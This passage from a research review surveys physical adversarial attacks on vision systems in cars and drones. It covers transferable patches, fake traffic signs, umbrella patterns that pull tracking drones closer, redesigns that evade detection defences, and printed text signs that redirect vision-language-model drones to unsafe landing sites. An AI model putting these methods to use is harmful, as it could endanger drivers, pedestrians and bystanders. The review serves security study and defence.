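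A fleet whose devices all run the same model file can still contain several kinds of camera hardware. Cidon and colleagues cite reports that phones sold as the same model sometimes have different image processors. A car maker that changes its camera supplier during production would also create a fleet with mixed camera hardware.

### Designing one object for many cameras

An attacker can prepare for this variety. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, designed a printed patch that hides its wearer from a person detector on many cameras. They trained a network to imitate an image processor with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction, and then set up a contest:

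P* = arg max_P min_Θ L( g( f(P; Θ) ), y )

Here P is the patch, Θ the six settings, f the simulated processor, g the detector, y the correct answer and L the detector's error. The program changes the patch for 20 steps to raise the error, then changes the settings for 20 steps to lower it, and repeats. A patch that works under the least favourable settings should also work on cameras the attacker has never tested.

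The team photographed people wearing the patches with two cameras and four phones, all from different manufacturers, and ran the same type of detector on the photos. AdvPatch, a well-known patch from 2019, hid the wearer in 0% to 35% of photos, depending on the device. The new patch did so in 90% to 100%. Each of these figures comes from 20 photos, so one photo changes it by five percentage points.

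AdvPatch differs from the new patch in more than its handling of cameras, so a better comparison is a version of the team's own patch designed without the simulated processor. That version succeeded in 55% to 85% of photos. Simulating the processor raised average success from 70% to 96%. Phan and colleagues' low transfer rates are therefore a poor guide to what a prepared attacker could achieve, although the two studies used different tasks and kinds of attack.

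Cameras also see an object from different positions. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) counted how many patches fooled three cameras in different positions at once. One design method, Transcender-MC, produced 11% more such patches than an older method, ShapeShifter, and the distance to the cameras strongly affected the result. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed patches 24 centimetres wide worked consistently well from straight ahead, but that their success at 30 degrees to either side was only "acceptable".

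### Related versions of one model

The attacker's copy is often a model related to the target rather than an identical one. Zhang and colleagues cite *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) as evidence that examples made on one phone work on others with the same app. But that study made its examples on a related model and didn't test whether they transfer between phones.

Huang and Chen extracted TensorFlow Lite models from Android apps. The format can run a model but does not support the training calculations an attack needs. To work around this, they looked for the public network each model was based on, since many developers start from a public network and retrain some of its layers for their own task. They compared the extracted layers and weights with those of public networks to identify the base and the layers the developer had left unchanged. They then retrained the same base to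 separate the class they wanted to attack from one other class, and used the result to design adversarial images.

The retraining made attacks much more successful. Images of a stop sign fooled a traffic-sign classifier 34% of the time when made on the unmodified public base, and 72% of the time when made on the retrained model. The rate rose to 78% if the second class was the one the target most often confused with a stop sign. For a class of flower, the three rates were 14%, 38% and 48%. Each test used 50 images. The same group's earlier study, *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), found that attacks were more than three times as successful when the attacker knew the base model, and that apps whose models stayed closer to their public base were easier to fool.

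Huang and Chen then tried the method on 53 apps from Google Play that used retrained public models, and succeeded against 38 of them (71.7%). In the three apps they describe in detail, the attack fooled a skin-cancer detector on 94% of images, a traffic-sign reader on 76% and a banknote reader on 56%. Some of the 15 failures occurred because the app lacked a readable list of its classes or the researchers couldn't find enough training images, so those failures don't show that the models resist attack.

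A software update also creates a related version of a model, and an attacker may have extracted the earlier one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Beyond Crash* for a driving model that turns camera images into a planned path. In their attack, a car with a screen on its back drives ahead of the victim. The screen shows patches designed to make the victim steer left, right or straight ahead, and the attacker switches between them to lead the victim along a different route.

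The team designed the patches on one version of a driving model called TCP and tried them on two others. One is a variant with different internal dimensions and output layers, and the other is apparently the same variant after further training. All three share a ResNet-34 backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The models are therefore closely related, although the paper describes the test as a black-box attack.

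It reports two measures for four simulated routes. Route compliance is the greatest distance the victim travels along the attacker's route, divided by the route's length. Steering compliance is the share of patch changes after which the victim's steering shifts in the intended direction. For the first variant, route compliance was 100% on all four routes, and steering compliance ranged from 73% to 100%. For the second, route compliance was 100% on two routes, 89% on another and 79% on the last, and steering compliance ranged from 71% to 76%.

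Both measures overstate the attack's success. The attacker's route starts where the victim's planned route does, so a car that ignored the patches would still cover the part of the attacker's route before the first junction where the two divide. A car whose steering shifted at random would comply with about half the patch changes.

A third measure, hijacking success, requires the victim to arrive within a few metres of the attacker's chosen destination. Attackers who knew the model succeeded on 34 of 39 routes, but Sun and colleagues do not report this measure for the transfer test. In another of their experiments, four runs covered 98–99% of the route and still failed. The transfer runs that covered 79% and 89% probably failed too, so the further training may have protected the victim on two of the four routes. Four routes are too few to estimate how much protection an update gives.

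### Separately trained models

Evidence on transfer between unrelated models is harder to find, partly because papers label many kinds of test as transfer. Sun and colleagues also cite their success against two very different driving models, TCP and SimLingo, as a sign of transferability. But they appear to have designed patches for each model with knowledge of its weights, which would make these two separate attacks.

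Zhang and colleagues' retraining test is a useful measurement, although the team trained the models for the same task on the same data. Retraining stopped 44% of the attacks at the lowest perturbation strength and 30% at the highest, so 56% and 70% respectively still worked on a model that shared no weights with the attacker's copy. The increase with strength fits the alignment rule.

Devices from two competing manufacturers would normally also differ in their training data and network design, and probably in their cameras. Each difference should reduce transfer further, but the retraining test can't measure by how much.

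### How failures add up across a fleet

A transfer rate is an average over many inputs, so it can hide the main risk to a fleet. Suppose a maker has 1,000 cars on the road, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a given sign. The expected number of failures is ten whether the cars fail independently or all together.

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of misreading a sign. If the failures are independent, the number of cars that misread it will usually be near ten, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the chance of more than 20 failures is below 0.2%. If the failures are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that every car reads the sign correctly and a 1% chance that all 1,000 misread it.

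An attacker can exploit shared failures by testing sign designs on their own car, where one in a hundred will work on average, and putting only a working design on the street. Every other car will then fail if failures are perfectly shared, but the testing doesn't help if failures are independent, because each other car still has a 1% chance of failing.

Real fleets probably lie somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that one car fails and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two cars, from 0 for independent to 1 for perfectly shared. The chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the chance that another car fails once the attacker's own car has failed:

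P(other fails | own fails) = p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, this is 10.9%, so the attacker can expect about 109 of the other 999 cars to fail. Testing at home is therefore worthwhile even when the correlation is weak. With ρ = 0.3, about 307 would fail.

Differences in hardware divide a fleet into groups. Suppose half of the 1,000 cars have a Mali-C71 image processor and half a Myriad 2, and the attacker has an input that works on their own Mali-C71. Phan and colleagues found that about 34% of attacks designed for the Mali-C71 also worked on the Myriad 2. This is a percentage of inputs, not cars, so if every car received the same raw sensor data, all 500 cars with the Mali-C71 would fail, and there would be about a one-in-three chance that the other 500 would all fail too. Otherwise, those 500 would all be safe. On a real road, differences in distance, light and dirt on the lens would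 make the failures less uniform within each group.

How much less uniform is unknown. A limited search found no study that tested one physical object on many units of the same product. Wei and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it used one unit each of six different products. To estimate ρ, researchers would need to record which units failed on each object, because the average failure rate is the same whether the failures are independent or shared.

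## Tests on production cars

Researchers usually can't inspect the model inside a production car, so they put a printed sign or a screen in front of the car and watch what appears on the dashboard. In six studies from 2019 to 2025, researchers tested ten cars and reported success rates from 6.67%, for attacks meant to hide a sign, to 97%, for an attack meant to make one appear. Many cars store the signs they have detected, which explains part of the difference.

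### The early tests, one car at a time

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a single Tesla Model S. The team gained administrator rights on the car's Autopilot computer through a flaw that Tesla later fixed. They could then replace the camera's images with their own and read the network's scores, which was far more access than any later team had. They still treated the network as a black box, because Tesla had converted it to 8-bit arithmetic and compiled some custom layers.

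The team first targeted the wipers. A network uses camera images of the windscreen to compute a rain score between 0 and 1, and the wipers start when the score is high enough. Each query took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need a great many queries, such as ZOO or training a surrogate. The team instead kept 50 candidate patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the best patterns found so far. This raised one image's score from 0.01 to 0.82 with a change that people could hardly see. They then showed patterns on a television in view of the camera and used the car's own scores to improve them, and the wipers started on a dry windscreen.

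The team also attacked lane recognition. To hide a lane line from the system, they needed patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and they concluded that this part of the system was robust. Creating a false line was easier. A few small stickers on the road at an intersection led the self-steering car towards the oncoming lane. The team does not report how many runs they made. They point out that neither attack requires breaking into the victim's car, but they designed and tested the patterns on the same car and did not try them on a second Tesla.

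In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues could see only which speed limit their unnamed car's sign reader had recognised. They trained two surrogate models on German speed-limit signs and used them to design about 1,500 altered signs. Printing them all would have been expensive, so they showed the signs on a television, photographed the screen from different angles and distances, and gave the photos to a third classifier. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly. The team picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size, and drove past them on a test track at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour.

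About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. That rate covers only the most promising designs, so it isn't a good estimate for an average one. It also depends on the definition of success. Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a success when the sign reader froze for about a minute and as a failure when it ignored the altered sign, even though a hiding attack aims to make the reader ignore the sign.

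The third test, in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022), used one new car, also unnamed, that reads only speed limit signs. The team designed their altered signs on a surrogate, the public object detector YOLO v5, which they had trained on traffic signs. They altered one 40 km/h sign to go undetected and another to look like a different sign. The car's screen did not show the 40 km/h limit after the car passed either one. The team had measured success on the surrogate over hundreds of video frames, but a later team confirmed with them that they tried each attack on the car only once.

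Jia and colleagues also tried their signs on four other academic detectors. The hiding attack worked in 71% to 98% of frames, while the appearing attack worked in 12% to 55%. The team explained that erasing a sign's features is easier than imitating them. In a real car, sign memory can make the appearing attack more successful than the hiding attack.

### Four car models and 30 combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They do not name the models, under an agreement with the manufacturers.

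Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 from 2018, SIB from 2019, and FTE, the attack by Jia and colleagues. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three. In the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time for RP2 (published rate 63.5%), 84.5% for SIB (published rate 60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (published rate 98.8%).

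The team designed each attack on two public surrogates, the detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognizes only stop signs, two recognize only speed limits, and one recognizes both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates for each pair, the total was 30 combinations.

The team ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign as it passed, which is when the driver needed the information. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

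Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, one using RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB designed on YOLO v5. The attacks therefore succeeded in six of 90 runs, or 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. FTE, which had worked on Jia and colleagues' car, failed on all four cars tested here.

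The two averages measure different things. The 51.6% comes from tests on academic models, mostly scored frame by frame, while the 6.67% is the share of whole drives in which the car never displayed the sign. When Wang and colleagues tried their rebuilt attacks on six academic detectors, the models missed the stop sign in 39.1% of frames on average. Part of the drop therefore comes from counting drives instead of frames.

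Whether an attack worked evidently depended almost entirely on the combination of design, car and sign, so the 6.67% is also not the chance that an altered sign will work on a given drive. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the probability that six successes would fill exactly two sets of three runs would be less than one in a million. An attacker who owned the vulnerable car would have found that two of the six stop-sign designs worked and could have discarded the other four before approaching a victim, while an owner of any of the other three cars would have found no design that worked.

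Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works only some of the time. An attack that succeeds on half of all runs would fail all three with a probability of one in eight. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours for each car, and the light would have changed completely in that time.

They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands. Different models from the same brand may use different cameras and software, so the real share could be much smaller.

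### How sign memory works

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the team parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four car models behaved as if the sign were still there. They had stored its type and position, and cleared them only after passing the spot. The fourth, which reads only stop signs, did not store the sign.

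Ordinary tracking software keeps an object for a few seconds at most after the detector loses it, but sign memory lasts until the car has passed the sign, however long that takes. This suits driving, because a speed limit begins at the sign and a stop sign applies until the car reaches it.

A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose there are n such moments, and the attack has the same chance p of working at each, independently of the others. Then

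hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, a hiding attack succeeds on about 35% of drives and an appearing attack on almost 100%. An appearing attack that works at only 10% of moments would still succeed on 65% of drives.

In practice, p changes with distance. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply separate probabilities for each stretch of road, and calculate the number of moments from the distance d over which the sign is visible, the car's speed v, and the time t that the car needs to store a sign:

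n = d / (v × t)

They applied this to frame-by-frame measurements of printed stop signs at distances up to 30 metres. The table compares the share of frames in which detectors missed the sign with the estimated share of drives on which a car with sign memory would miss it. "Own model" means the detector the team used to design the attack, and "other models" means the average over six others.

| Attack | Own model, frames | Own model, drives | Other models, frames | Other models, drives |
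|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail because it is weak at one distance. RP2 hid the sign from its own model in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car with sign memory would very probably detect the sign in that closer range and display it.

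The SIB team also published an appearing attack. On the model it was built on, it worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding attack. With sign memory, however, it succeeds in an estimated 87.6% of drives, against 45.1% for the hiding attack. On other models, the estimates are 64.2% for the appearing attack and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

The average over other models is 12.6% of drives, which is much closer than the frame-based figures to the 6.67% measured on the cars. Sign memory can't be the whole explanation, because all six attacks also failed on the car without it.

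### Whether the moments are independent

The formulas treat the moments as independent, but a detector's misses may cluster because the print and the light barely change from one moment to the next. If the moments were perfectly correlated, an attack with p = 0.9 would work at all ten moments on 90% of drives and at none on the rest, so hiding and appearing would each succeed on 90% of drives. With partial correlation, hiding would succeed on between 35% and 90% of drives.

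Even if the successes were not independent, hiding would never be easier than appearing for the same pattern of successes, because an attack that works at every moment has also worked at least once. The size of the gap between the two does depend on independence.

The result also depends heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The cars stored a sign shown for one second, but the team did not test shorter times. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. If t is one second, the car has about two chances to store the sign, and an attack with p = 0.9 hides it on 81% of drives. If a single frame is enough and the camera takes 20 frames a second, the car has about 45 chances and the attack succeeds on less than 1% of drives. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, so the estimates in the table combine these very different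 cases.

By the same reasoning, driving at 5 miles per hour made hiding harder than it would be on a normal road. At that speed, the last 30 metres take about 13 seconds. With t = 1 second, an attack with p = 0.9 would succeed on 25% of drives at 5 miles per hour, compared with 81% at 30. If the moments are strongly correlated, speed matters much less.

If each slow drive had 13 independent moments, an attack would have to work at about 98% of them to have even a 50% chance of hiding the sign on three drives in a row. Yet RP2 and SIB, the designs in the two successful combinations, fooled other academic detectors in only about 40% of frames. Either this car's model was much easier to fool with these two designs than the academic models were, or the moments were far from independent. Wang and colleagues suggest the first explanation, and mention that car makers may use older model designs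 or set their systems to avoid false alarms. The test results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a dashboard does not show how the detector performed in each frame.

### What a copy of the car's own model might add

All the attacks in the 30 combinations used public surrogate models. The team had no copy of any car's model and didn't try to extract one. The 6.67% therefore measures how well published attacks transfer to unknown models. It can't be used to estimate the success rate of an attacker who has read the weights out of a car's computer.

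Such an attacker would have exact gradients and could find each design's weak distances before printing anything. The "own model" columns in the table suggest that exact gradients help less than one might expect. Even with full knowledge of the detector, RP2 and FTE would hide a stop sign on only about 5% to 7% of drives past a car with sign memory. But their designers did not know about sign memory and had no reason to strengthen each attack at its weakest distance. An attacker who knew about it could do so, but no one has published a test of such an attack on a production car.

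Keen Lab's work comes closest to a test with the real model, because the team could query the actual network as often as time allowed. The team fooled the wipers and created a false lane, but could not hide a real lane line without conspicuous patches. They tested only one car with 2018 software, so the results give little indication of how a current model would perform.

### Signs made with image generators

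An attacker can also make a fake sign with a text-to-image generator, using a prompt that asks for a stop sign without some of the features people use to recognise one, such as the word "STOP". This requires no surrogate model and no queries to the target. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, printed images made this way and showed them to a Tesla Model 3, which detected 73% of them as stop signs.

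How serious the 73% is depends on whether people would also mistake the pictures for stop signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed study participants images made with the same method. When the image contained the word "STOP", 68% of participants said it showed a real stop sign. Leaving out the word cut this to 26%, but it also cut the share of images that eight academic detectors recognised as stop signs in simulated scenes, from 45.8% to 15.3%.

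Ma and colleagues built a stronger attack called DiffSign, which does use a surrogate, again YOLO v5. The generator turns random noise into a picture, and the attack adjusts that noise, along with one of the generator's text inputs, to reduce a loss with two parts:

L = L_similarity + λ × L_detection

The first part is small when the picture matches the attacker's description, for instance a ghost painted on a board. The second is small when the surrogate is confident that the picture is the chosen sign, and λ sets the balance between them. For each of the surrogate's most relevant detections, the second part adds

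max(0, T − c)²

where c is the surrogate's confidence in the chosen sign and T is the confidence it needs to report one. With T = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the penalty is 0.09, and it falls to zero once c reaches 0.5. The surrogate is essential here. When the team removed the detection part, the success rate in simulated scenes fell from over 80% to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed limits.

Designs made on one surrogate often work poorly on other models. The older SIB appearing attack fooled its own surrogate in 98.6% of simulated scenes, but the seven other detectors in only 0.5% to 20.4%. DiffSign transferred better, with success rates of 42% to 100% on detectors other than its own surrogate. This may be because detectors seem to rely more on shape and colour, and models trained on similar signs could easily do the same. When the DiffSign team left the word "STOP" out of its prompts, only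 19% of people still recognised a stop sign, but the detector still did in 82% of images. The team says the reasons for the strong transfer remain poorly understood.

The team then drove two cars from leading brands past printed DiffSign images, ten times for each arrangement. One fake sign represented a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "children crossing" warning, and the team tested each one straight ahead and to the side. The cars displayed the fake sign on 97% of drives. Between runs, the team moved the car away so that a sign stored during one run could not count in the next.

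The 97% is compatible with the 6.67% from the hiding tests because the cars and designs were different, and sign memory helps an appearing attack. At night, for example, DiffSign's stop sign fooled the surrogate in only 47.8% of frames, but if a car had five independent chances to detect the sign and remembered any detection, the sign would still appear on 96% of drives. The team did not test this on a car at night, and two cars are a small sample for concluding that such signs work on most models.

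### Depth errors from repeating patterns

Some attacks exploit the method of measurement instead of a particular trained model. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from how far an object shifts between the two pictures. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses, and s the shift in pixels, the distance is

Z = f × B / s

To find s, the software takes a patch in one picture and looks for the best match in the other. A pattern that repeats every few pixels has several equally good matches. With f = 700 pixels and B = 12 centimetres, an object 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match the wrong stripe, find a shift of 8 or 16 pixels, and calculate a distance of 10.5 or 5.25 metres.

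Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used such patterns to control the estimated distance of real obstacles. On one commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The attack also worked on depth-estimating neural networks, and needed no surrogate model or gradients. In a driving test, half a second of the false reading triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 kilometres per hour.

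Not every repeating pattern works. *DepthVanish* (2025), another study of stereo cameras, reports that a simple repeated patch 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, so its method also optimises the spacing within the pattern. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace their effect to the way a camera samples and calibrates its pixels, so a pattern that does not suit the camera may have no effect. They tested cameras and driving software, and they name no production car. If the attack carries over to cars, keeping the model's weights secret would not prevent it.

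### From a wrong display to a wrong manoeuvre

Of the six studies on production cars, only Keen Lab's reports a change in how the car drove. The others recorded which sign the car recognised. Many cars only show the driver the signs they recognise, and the driver can still see the real sign through the windscreen, so a missing icon matters only if the driver relies on it. A recognition error could be much more serious in a car that brakes or changes speed by itself in response to signs.

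In Wang and colleagues' 2023 simulations, previously published attacks that hide stop signs never made the car run one, but attacks redesigned around the car's braking distance often did. The simulated car used an ordinary tracker, however, and a system with sign memory could still have stored the sign from an early detection. The team later tried three other attacks on production cars, leaving out the redesigned one because nobody had shown that it transfers between models.

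A car can display a stop sign correctly and still fail to stop if it detects the sign too late. If an attack hides the sign until the car is 10 metres away, the car then detects and displays it, so the attack counts as a failure in the 30-combination test. But the simulated car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 miles per hour, so a car that depended on this detection at that speed would run the stop sign.

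Appearing attacks can also fail when the car detects the fake sign too late. Ma and colleagues put fake stop signs into a driving simulator and ran each attack ten times. The car stopped every time for DiffSign and never for the older attacks. It recognised the SIB sign only at close range, too late to affect the driving. In a real car with sign memory, the same late detection could still make the dashboard display a stop sign.

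Researchers have begun to call for tests that cover the whole chain, from the printed object to the movement of the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for running these tests on physical hardware in a closed loop, where each steering or braking decision changes what the camera sees next. A parked car or a recorded video can't reproduce this feedback. For example, if a car brakes slightly for a fake sign, its camera has the sign in view for longer, and the car may then confirm or correct the mistake.

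## Tests on drones

A camera drone that follows a person judges distance by the size of the box its tracking software draws around the person in the image. The drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size, so an attacker who shrinks the box can make the drone fly closer. Researchers have done this to three consumer drones in flight. Other teams have misled drones with sound or printed text, though they tried the text only on simulated drones.

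### How a drone keeps its distance

The user selects a person on the screen. The tracker stores that view as a template, searches each new frame for the best match, and outputs a box with a confidence score. The drone turns and changes height to keep the box centered in the picture.

An object of height s at distance d has a height in the image of

p = f × s / d

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose the drone is following a person 1.7 metres tall at 12 metres. If the box closes on a patch only 0.5 metres tall, the drone reacts as if the person had moved away, and flies forward until the patch looks as tall as the person did:

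new distance = 12 × 0.5 / 1.7 ≈ 3.5 metres

The drone stops there because the box is back to its old size. To bring the drone within half a metre, the attacker would have to shrink the box to a patch about 7 centimetres tall.

### Umbrellas designed on known models

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas that a person can open, point at a drone and hide behind. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of four open tracking models: MixFormer, which uses the newer transformer design, and three versions of SiamRPN, an older convolutional tracker.

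The team made two kinds of pattern. The simpler kind pulls the box onto one fixed region of the umbrella. For the stronger kind, they simulated the view from a series of decreasing distances and optimised the pattern for all of them, so that the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches.

In the physical tests, a team member carried the drone towards the umbrella, instead of flying it, for safety. Each run continued until the box regained its original size. Every run ended within 9 metres, which the team took as the range of a net gun. But the runs began at seven distances from 6 to 12 metres, so some started inside that range.

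The results at half a metre, the team's threshold for a crash, are more informative. The simpler patterns never brought the drone that close, but the stronger ones, which the team tested on MixFormer and one version of SiamRPN, always did. A box that closes on a fixed region makes the drone stop at a fixed distance, which fits these results. The team carried the drone by hand, so the tests left out wind, momentum and any safety checks in the flight software. The person and place were also the same as in the videos the team had used to design the patterns.

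### Transfer between tracking models

The team also applied each pattern digitally to recorded video and ran the other three trackers on it. A frame counted as a success if the box lay inside the umbrella, covered less than a set share of the umbrella's area, and had a confidence score above a set minimum. The transfer score is the average success rate over nine size limits and nine confidence minimums, both ranging from 10% to 90%.

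The stronger patterns averaged 53.6% on the models they were designed for, and the simpler ones averaged 33.9%. On other models, the simpler patterns did better, scoring 13.1% against 4.0% for the stronger ones. The simpler MixFormer pattern transferred best, at 18.2%.

That pattern looks roughly like a standing person, so any tracker following a person might lock onto it. The stronger pattern is a cascade of nested shapes that exploits details of one model at each distance. A different model's gradients are unlikely to align with all those details. An attacker would therefore do better with the simpler pattern unless they had the drone's own tracker.

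### Flights with three consumer drones

Xie and colleagues then tried the umbrellas on three commercial drones whose trackers they had not seen. They made ten flights with each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

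Only the simpler MixFormer umbrella worked, and it worked on all three drones. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen shows the box shrinking to a small part of the pattern while the drone descends and flies forward. To show the consequences, the team caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and hit the HoverAir with the umbrella. Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

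As a control, the team opened a plain black umbrella in ten tests, and none of the drones reacted. The effect therefore depended on the pattern, not just on the umbrella hiding the person. But the control doesn't show that the pattern had to be adversarial. In the video tests, an umbrella with a photo of the tracked person scored 36.0%, slightly more than the simpler patterns, and the team describes no flights with one. If a printed photo works as well on commercial drones, an attacker doesn't need a tracking model.

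### Why low scores went with successful flights

The transfer score is strict, which partly explains why it was only 18.2% when the attack succeeded in six or eight flights out of ten. A pattern that always shrank the box to 75% of the umbrella's area, with very high confidence, would pass only the two loosest of the nine size limits and so score 22%. Yet on an umbrella one metre across, that box would be about 87 centimetres tall, and a drone following a 1.7-metre person at 12 metres would come to within about 6 metres.

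The score also treats every frame separately, while a tracker looks for its target near the previous box, so one error can lead to another. Sign memory can protect a car once it has detected the real sign, but a following drone keeps reacting to its latest box. The two smaller drones had only about 1.5 metres to cover. Xie and colleagues suspect that these drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on tracking quality.

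Selection also matters, because the 13.1% average includes patterns that failed on every commercial drone, and an attacker who owns the same product could discard those beforehand. The commercial trackers may also resemble MixFormer more than the SiamRPN models do. The flights can't distinguish between these explanations, because the team did not know which trackers the products use.

### Getting past consistency checks

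Some defences compare a tracker's box with other evidence and raise an alarm if the two don't fit. Xie and colleagues redesigned their patterns to get past three of these defences, in tests on recorded video and in a simulator.

PercepGuard examines the shape and movement of the last ten boxes and raises an alarm if they don't look like a pedestrian's. It flagged 60.7% of the original attacks. The team then added a term to the optimisation that kept the box in human proportions, and the alarm rate fell to 2.8%, compared with 0.7% for ordinary tracking.

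VOGUES compares the tracker's box with that of a separate person detector and also checks the person's pose. The redesigned patterns lowered the share of attacks it caught from 88.8% to 52.4%. An ordinary umbrella also set it off 66.3% of the time. An operator who loosened the check enough to avoid these false alarms would probably let most of the attacks through.

The third defence, VisionGuard, checks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own motion. In the simulator, it raised no alarm during the attack at any setting the team tried, even those where normal following triggered one. This result comes from a single attack sequence.

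The patterns redesigned to get past the checks scored at most about ten percentage points lower than the originals on the model they were designed for, and those for one SiamRPN version scored higher. The adaptive attacker in these tests also had full knowledge of the tracker. The team did not test the redesigned patterns on the commercial drones.

### Moving the camera with sound

Drone cameras usually hang in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to cancel out movement. Sound at the gyroscope's resonant frequency creates false motion readings, and the gimbal swings the camera to compensate. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to make a drone's tracker switch from one person to another. The attacker first measures how an identical gimbal responds to sound, then runs a surrogate tracker during the attack to plan the signal.

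The team reports a 95.5% success rate in physical tests, counting both switched and lost targets as successes. That figure averages results from ten benchtop set-ups, which ran open trackers, and one in flight. In flight, the built-in tracker of a commercial drone switched to the wrong person in six of ten trials and lost its target in two more. The drone was hovering at about 5 metres. The team had attached a sound transducer and a motion sensor to it, so this version of the attack requires access to the victim's drone.

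The choice of surrogate mattered here too, because attacks transferred poorly between trackers that rely on motion and trackers that rely on appearance. Attacks built on the appearance-based surrogate worked better against the commercial drone, which suggested to the team that the drone's own tracker also relies on appearance. An attacker could run the same comparison on a purchased drone without extracting anything from it.

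### Very small drones

Researchers have also designed patches for the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) and its follow-up, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), target PULP-Frontnet, a network that lets the drone follow a person.

PULP-Frontnet estimates a person's position in metres and the direction they are facing, rather than drawing a box around them. The controller uses this estimate to set the drone's next position. If the drone should stay 1 metre away and a patch raises the estimated distance from 1 metre to 2, the drone flies about a metre closer. The network is public, so an attacker can design patches on an exact copy without extracting it from a drone. A successful attack on it would therefore not show how hard it is to copy the model in a closed product.

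### Signs that a drone can read

Some experimental drones choose a landing site or identify a car using a vision-language model, which takes images and a question and replies in words. Such a model can read text in images, so an attacker can try to give it instructions on a sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) automated the design of these signs in *CHAI*. A language model generates short phrases, and a search program then looks for the combination of phrase and colours that misleads the target model on the most images. The attacker must be able to query the target model but doesn't need its weights.

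The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 68.1% for emergency landing, 95.5% for aerial tracking and 81.8% for driving. The detailed results in the current version differ for landing and tracking. They cover two models, GPT-4o and the smaller, open InternVL2.5, and two sets of images, those used to design the signs and new ones.

| Task | GPT-4o, design images | GPT-4o, new images | InternVL, design images | InternVL, new images | InternVL, new images without a sign |
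|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 72.8% | 71.4% | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Tracking | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |
| Driving | 81.8% | 81.9% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |

The last column matters because InternVL often gave the attacker's answer without any sign that anything was wrong. On new images, GPT-4o did so at most 2.1% of the time.

All the drone images came from simulators, and the driving images were real street photos that the team edited digitally. In another simulation, the drone's movements changed what its camera captured next. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to a hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

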